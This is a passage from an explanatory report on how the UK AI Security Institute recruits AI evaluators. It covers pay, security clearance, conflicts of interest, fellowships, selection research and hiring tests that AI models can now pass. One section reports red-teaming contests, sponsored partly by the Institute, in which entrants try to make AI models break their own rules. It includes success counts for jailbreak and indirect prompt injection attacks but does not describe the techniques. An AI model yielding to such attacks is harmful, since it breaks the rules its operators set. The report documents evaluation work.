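2. A short screening interview.
3. A take-home work test.
4. A technical interview about the test.
5. A behavioural interview.
6. A conversation with senior leaders.

The successful candidate then needed security clearance, so AISI could hardly have hired anyone for this job in a week.

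Wallich thought that slow and restrictive clearance procedures kept out useful people. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but clearance depends on how long someone has lived in Britain, so experts who have not lived there long may be unable to share their knowledge in classified meetings. AISI's careers page lists at least two years of recent residence for Security Clearance (SC), which many government jobs require, and at least ten for Developed Vetting, the highest level. But the cyber team's advert, which asks for SC, says that applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years.

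Even under the shorter period, an American who moved to London for a 24-month appointment would reach two years' residence just as the appointment ended. Not every role at AISI needs clearance, and the word "normally" in the advert suggests some flexibility, so the rule does not keep foreign researchers out altogether. But those without clearance may be unable to see intelligence on which threats matter most.

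Some of these problems seem to have eased. Irving, who by 2026 was AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government had in many ways lessened. He thought this was self-reinforcing, because officials who see results tend to allow more freedom. He was fond of the institute and was looking for a successor, so he was probably more inclined than Wallich to describe it favourably.

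### More money and fewer senior staff

On 24 October 2026, four days before the budget, the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The extra money is almost twice AISI's annual budget. At the top salary plus pension, it would pay for about 720 years of an evaluator's work, though AISI also has to spend money on computing and grants.

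More money does not remove the £145,000 limit, however. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for someone to work on pay and retention. The advertisement, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, says the institute's labour market "looks very different from most of the Civil Service" and that the job would include developing "non-standard reward approaches". AISI evidently did not think its existing allowance had solved the problem.

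The evidence is mixed on whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) struggles to fill ordinary technical posts. On 12 October its job board had only eight listings, four of which invited expressions of interest rather than applications for a particular vacancy. In late November its careers page showed no open technical roles, although the page may have been out of date. An organisation with dozens of unfilled posts would normally advertise more of them, but AISI may have been approaching candidates directly, or it may not yet have decided how to spend the new money.

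The shortage of leaders is clearer. One of the October listings was for a research director. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, had become interim director in 2025, when the founding director was promoted within DSIT, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November 2026 AISI had two new directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Irving left to start a research organisation in California, for family reasons. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

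None of the three is known to have left over money, so higher pay might not have kept them. Because a large part of the field lives in California, an employer in London will lose some people for reasons unconnected with the job.

AISI also has more to do. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, and the institute was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The budget had included £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but Burnham's office did not say how much of it would go to AISI.

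### The United States and the European Union

The American equivalent was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. If an evaluator cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers. The centre has recruited from the same small field as AISI. In 2024 it appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. American agencies can normally give permanent civil service jobs only to US citizens, so they are less free than AISI to hire foreign researchers.

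The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, also advertised for technology specialists in 2024. The posts were for contract agents, who are EU staff on fixed-term contracts and standard pay scales and normally have to be EU citizens. The office has put some evaluation work out to tender as well, which lets it use specialists who would not take those jobs.

The AI Office supervises companies under the EU's AI Act and can demand information from them, an advantage that does not depend on its staff. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the leading models were trained. They have to work out from the outside what a company's own engineers may already know, so AISI depends more on the skill of the people it hires.

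### Conflicts of interest

AISI needs people who understand AI companies, and many of those people have worked for one or own shares in one. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the government. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it might soon be worth $900 billion. His stake would have grown less than the company's value, because new shares issued in the meantime would have diluted it. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times.

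Hogarth had to sell his shares as chair, but it is not clear whether junior evaluators have to do the same. An evaluator with shares in a company that AISI tests would have a direct financial interest in the result. The cyber team's advert covers clearance, nationality, fraud checks and the use of AI in applications, but does not mention shareholdings. AISI may ask about them later in the process.

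An evaluator's future job can create a conflict of interest, just as a past one can. An evaluator on a two-year term knows that AI companies are the most likely next employers, and might hesitate to embarrass one. Britain's Business Appointment Rules require former civil servants to get approval for certain outside jobs, and departments can impose conditions such as a waiting period. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these rules in *People Operations Lead* among the procedures its personnel staff must manage. Strict waiting periods would reduce the risk, but they would also put off the people AISI most wants, since few researchers would accept lower pay for two years and then a temporary ban on returning to their field.

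A secondment is harder still, because a secondee expects to return to the same employer. A researcher on loan from an AI company could not reasonably test that company's models or see confidential results about its competitors, though one on loan from a university would pose little difficulty.

AISI would also have to stay on good terms with the companies even if none of its staff had ever worked for one, because they can refuse to let it see a model before release. It is somewhat reassuring that, according to The New York Times, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and has continued to receive models to test.

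### Dominic Cummings's call for "misfits"

A few years before the taskforce, Downing Street had tried, with far fewer checks, to hire unusual people. On 2 January 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, posted an invitation on his personal blog for data scientists, economists, project managers and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills" to apply through a private email address. Cummings thought the civil service hired too many people of the same kind and had too few who understood mathematics and technology.

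One of the recruits, Andrew Sabisky, resigned on 17 February, a little over six weeks after the post appeared. Journalists had found old online remarks of his about race and intelligence. In another, a 2014 comment on Cummings's own blog, he had suggested compulsory contraception to prevent a "permanent underclass". Anyone who read what Sabisky had published under his own name could have found these remarks before he started work.

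One resignation is weak evidence about whether unconventional recruits do well. Sabisky was a contractor advising politicians, not an evaluator, and his departure was unrelated to his technical ability. His case is better evidence about background checks, because searching public websites would have taken little time or money and would not have put off any of the unusual candidates Cummings wanted.

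Cummings and AISI had a similar complaint about civil service recruitment, but AISI went to the regulator, gave up open competition only for certain posts, and kept its interviews, tests and vetting. Those checks take longer than recruiting through a private email address, but they make it more likely that someone will notice a problem before the recruit starts work.

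## Contests, referrals and fellowships as ways to find AI evaluators

Interviews and work tests help AISI choose among applicants, but someone has to find those applicants first. Employers of AI evaluators have tried three methods much like the School's: public contests, recommendations from people already in the field, and short training programmes for newcomers.

### Contests to break AI models

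Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, runs the best-documented contests. Entrants try to make AI models break their own rules, which is called red-teaming. The first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 entrants and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan.

AISI was the main sponsor of a much bigger contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI staff also helped calibrate the automatic judging and reviewed disputed results by hand, according to Gray Swan (2025). *Agent Red-Teaming* (Croft) puts the number of entrants at nearly 2,000. They made 1.8 million attempts, about 900 each, and succeeded 62,000 times.

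Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people, about 8 per cent of the entrants. The top ten won about $53,700 of the $171,800, or 31 per cent, and made at least 14 per cent of the successful attacks. The top five tied at 924 different combinations of model and forbidden behaviour. Since the contest had 44 forbidden behaviours and 924 is exactly 21 × 44, they had probably succeeded at every combination available. The organisers broke the tie by speed. The contest could identify a strong group, but it was a poor way to rank the people within it.

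The top ten also won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and AISI, but neither organisation seems to have published how many of them took a job. Croft writes that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen of its contest winners, a figure that includes both permanent staff and occasional workers. The contest brought one of them, who competed as Clovis Mint and was among the five leaders, into AI testing. He was already a security professional, and became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan while working in application security at Blizzard, a games company.

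AISI has continued to support these contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of a later contest between the end of 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses data from 464 entrants, whose attacks succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 conversations with 13 models. CAISI, as AISI's American equivalent was then called, reported that at least one attack had worked against every model. In October 2026, according to its *Latest News*, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge to find new red-teamers, open to people "of all backgrounds".

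Contests do not always find unknown people. OpenAI offered $500,000 for testing one of its models and attracted more than 600 teams. One of the ten winners was Holistic AI, an established company that sells AI governance software.

As a selection test, a red-teaming contest resembles the job much more closely than a crossword resembled codebreaking, because some of AISI's evaluators attack safeguards as their main work. But it tests only that part of evaluation, since entrants do not have to design experiments or interpret a model's failures.

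### Security contests that AI agents enter

Computer security has an older tradition of contests, called capture the flag, in which teams solve hacking problems to find hidden pieces of text. In the common "Jeopardy" format, each problem is separate and has its own point value. Employers have long looked for talent in the results.

AI agents can now compete too. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues entered their own agent in five series of contests and concluded in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that the Jeopardy format was "a solved game" for well-built agents. They asked what such contests still measure if a cheap program can do so well.

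They built the agent, so they have an interest in the answer, and their results are a little less impressive than their conclusion. In a contest with 163 teams, the agent solved 19 of the 20 problems and was sixth after three hours, but apparently finished 21st. Even so, a recruiter could no longer tell how much of a sixth-placed team's work its members had done.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend contests in which teams attack one another's systems while defending their own, because in December 2025 they thought only people could adapt as this requires. That advantage may not last, since by spring 2026 models could finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

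### Fellowships for newcomers

The fellowship with the most published data is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs people new to AI safety with experienced researchers, including some from AISI. It lasts 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. Fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000, housing and a computing budget. MATS says it had already trained 446 people over four years.

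About 2,200 people applied for that summer's programme and about 120, or one in eighteen, received offers (MATS, 2026). These figures come from an unsigned analysis of the programme's own data, dated 10 May 2026.

MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, though elsewhere it limits the claim to those who finished before 2025. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes an earlier survey in which 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment research. Only 72 people, or 46 per cent of the alumni, responded. The true share would be about 36 per cent if none of the others did such work and about 90 per cent if all of them did. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, so 78 per cent is more likely too high than too low.

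People counted as "working in AI safety" can also be in very different situations. MATS followed a group who stayed on for an extension after a 2024 programme. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for a PhD, and 17 per cent had found no job by December. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so succeeding.

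Some MATS graduates go on to work at AISI. One is Joseph Bloom, its head of model transparency, who recommends the programme in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. That page is meant to attract applicants, and one example doesn't show how many other graduates joined AISI.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and asked what had helped them. Among the reasons MATS lists, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three, which all help to convince an employer, were together mentioned more than twice as often. The programme seems to work partly as training and partly as a way to become known to employers. The results are probably too favourable, because the 123 respondents chose to reply.

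Longterm Wiki lists similar programmes, including a five-week course in London called ARENA and a six-month fellowship at Anthropic, which went on to hire more than 40 per cent of the fellows. These figures are unconfirmed. Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, now runs the relaunch of another programme, the Astra Fellowship, which GovInsider describes as a way to ease hiring bottlenecks in AI safety.

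### What research shows about referral

A mentor's reference is a form of referral. MATS reports that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was the kind most closely linked to getting into its programme. It was only modestly linked to how well mentors later rated the fellow, and most of that link disappeared once the analysts accounted for the rest of the application.

The best controlled evidence comes from a much more ordinary job. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, ran a randomised trial for 13 months in the 238 stores of a European grocery chain, with more than 10,000 workers. Some stores invited staff to recommend people they knew, some also paid a bonus, and the rest did neither. The trial had four main results:

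- Referred workers were 45 per cent less likely to leave than similar workers who had come by other routes.
- Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but those recruits stayed for less time than ones who came with smaller bonuses.
- Even with the largest bonus, only 5 per cent of new staff came by referral, and with no bonus nobody did.
- Staff turnover fell by about 15 per cent in stores with a scheme, including stores where nobody referred anyone.

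Surveys suggested that turnover fell mostly because staff felt respected when the company asked for their help. An institute whose staff could earn far more elsewhere might benefit in the same way. The trial is weaker evidence about the quality of referred hires in skilled work, because almost anyone's friends could do the job it studied. However, Friebel and colleagues report that earlier studies tend to find referred workers better than others, and sometimes more productive.

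Referrals also tend to bring in people similar to those making them. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder studied this in a recruitment drive for a company in Malawi (*Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, 2018). Men referred few women, and paying them according to how well their candidates did not change this. When the researchers asked specifically for female candidates, the men could name qualified ones. The experiment had 767 applicants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*.

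Welchman and his colleagues recruited in a similar way, although he did name Joan Clarke. The Malawi result suggests that members of Hut 6 knew some of the women it failed to recruit as cryptanalysts. Some members might have thought of a few if Welchman had asked. AISI could easily ask its staff to suggest someone from an unfamiliar university or country.

### How well selection methods predict performance

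Researchers measure how good a selection method is with a validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they later do the job. It is 0 if the scores are no guide at all and 1 if they predict performance perfectly. At 0.42, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above the average applicant will, on average, perform 0.42 standard deviations above average at work. In practice, about 64 in every 100 candidates who score in the top half will be in the top half at the job, compared with 50 if the employer had tossed a coin. (This assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.)

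For many years most people relied on the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of how well hiring methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, showed that many of its figures were too high. An employer can measure the performance only of people it has hired, and if it hired them for their high test scores, they all have similar scores. This makes the test seem to predict performance less well than it does, so researchers adjust the figure upwards. But about 80 per cent of the studies had tested existing staff, whose employers had usually chosen them in some other way, and researchers had applied the same large correction to those studies.

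The table gives the old and new figures from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Validity varies between workplaces, and in about nine out of ten it should be above the figure in the last column.

| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
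| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The figure for general ability has since fallen further, to 0.23. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) calculated it in *Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, using only studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples.

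In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and is scored in the same way. Structured interviews predict performance much better than free conversations, such as the chats over sherry that Calvocoressi described. The research supports keeping the structure and basing the questions on the job, though Wallich may be right that standardised panels miss some talent.

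Work samples and job-knowledge tests are of little use for choosing people who will learn the job after they arrive. The School could not have given a work-sample test to most of its early recruits, who had never seen a cipher, and MATS has the same difficulty with newcomers. Work samples can also make an employer's intake less diverse. The average gap between Black and white Americans' scores was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 on structured interviews.

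Most employers combine several methods, and the combinations do better than the figures for single methods suggest. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every possible combination of five common methods and found an average of 0.47, only slightly below the 0.51 that the old figures gave. All these results are averages over many kinds of job, so they may not fit AI evaluation closely.

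MATS has tried to check its own methods. Applicants in three cohorts took CodeSignal, a standard timed coding test. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, successful applicants outscored rejected ones in 70 to 78 per cent of pairwise comparisons. Among the fellows who got in, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

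MATS's analysts recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence against it is weaker than it looks, because only people who got in have ratings. Low scorers had to impress the reviewers in another way to get in, so they might do as well as high scorers even if the test was a good guide for applicants in general. The corrections in the older research were meant to solve this problem.

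Other parts of the application did not predict ratings very well either. Together they explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation, depending on the cohort. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that applications can show who is unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best candidates is "largely guesswork".

### Tests that an AI model can pass

The contestants in the Telegraph's newsroom attempted the crossword under supervision, and no machine could have solved it for them. An employer who sends out a technical test today has to consider how much of each answer came from an AI model.

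*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes Hume's attempts to keep a take-home hiring test useful at Anthropic. He designed it to select engineers who make AI models run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use AI, as they would at work. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic hired dozens of them.

He had to change the test as Anthropic's Claude models improved:

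1. By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost everyone within four hours.
2. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the start of a second version, with a two-hour limit. It lasted several months.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the second version in under an hour and matched the best human result within two.
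4. Hume wrote a new problem based on a difficult task from his own work. Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems.
5. He then replaced it with puzzles in a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language. Opus 4.5 failed at the puzzle he tried, and his colleagues could still do better than the model.

Hume considered banning AI, but a ban would have been hard to enforce and would not have reflected the job. He also rejected asking candidates to beat Claude, because people spend about half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, and their best strategy might be to sit back and watch Claude.

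The puzzles no longer resemble the work, which Hume regretted. He reported that scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but he had only early results. He had tested the puzzles on Opus 4.5, so a later model may well solve them. This makes the test more like the crossword, but Hume can compare its results with candidates' past work.

Other employers have changed less. Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants for a joint MATS project in 2026 a five-hour take-home test, according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. Longer tasks are harder for a model to finish alone, though Hume's experience suggests that this advantage shrinks with each new model. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* lets applicants use AI but requires every example to come from their own experience. Its cyber team also interviews applicants about the take-home test, which should expose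 anyone who can't explain their own answer.

In 2026 MATS gave 393 applicants a test of research judgement and flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. Those 24 scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the best group of honest applicants, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Anyone the markers missed would have looked like a very strong candidate. The mentors' teams chose only 3 of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the best group. The analysts also found that reviewers were marking down applications that a detector classified as AI-written, and recommended that MATS state its rules more clearly.

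### People without the usual credentials

There is some evidence that these routes can find good people with few credentials. Hume writes that several of Anthropic's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and that the company hired them confidently because of the take-home test. This is the best evidence available because it reflects how they performed at work. But these engineers speed up models rather than evaluate them, and Hume designed the test himself.

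There is less evidence about evaluators. Gray Swan has recruited at least fourteen people, some of whom now design tests, but Croft describes the background of only one, who already worked in security. The MATS surveys record where alumni went, but not how good they are at evaluation or what qualifications they had before they started.

Neither AISI nor Gray Swan seems to have compared evaluators hired through contests with those hired through ordinary applications. Gray Swan has an incentive to publicise only the contest winners who did well in the job.
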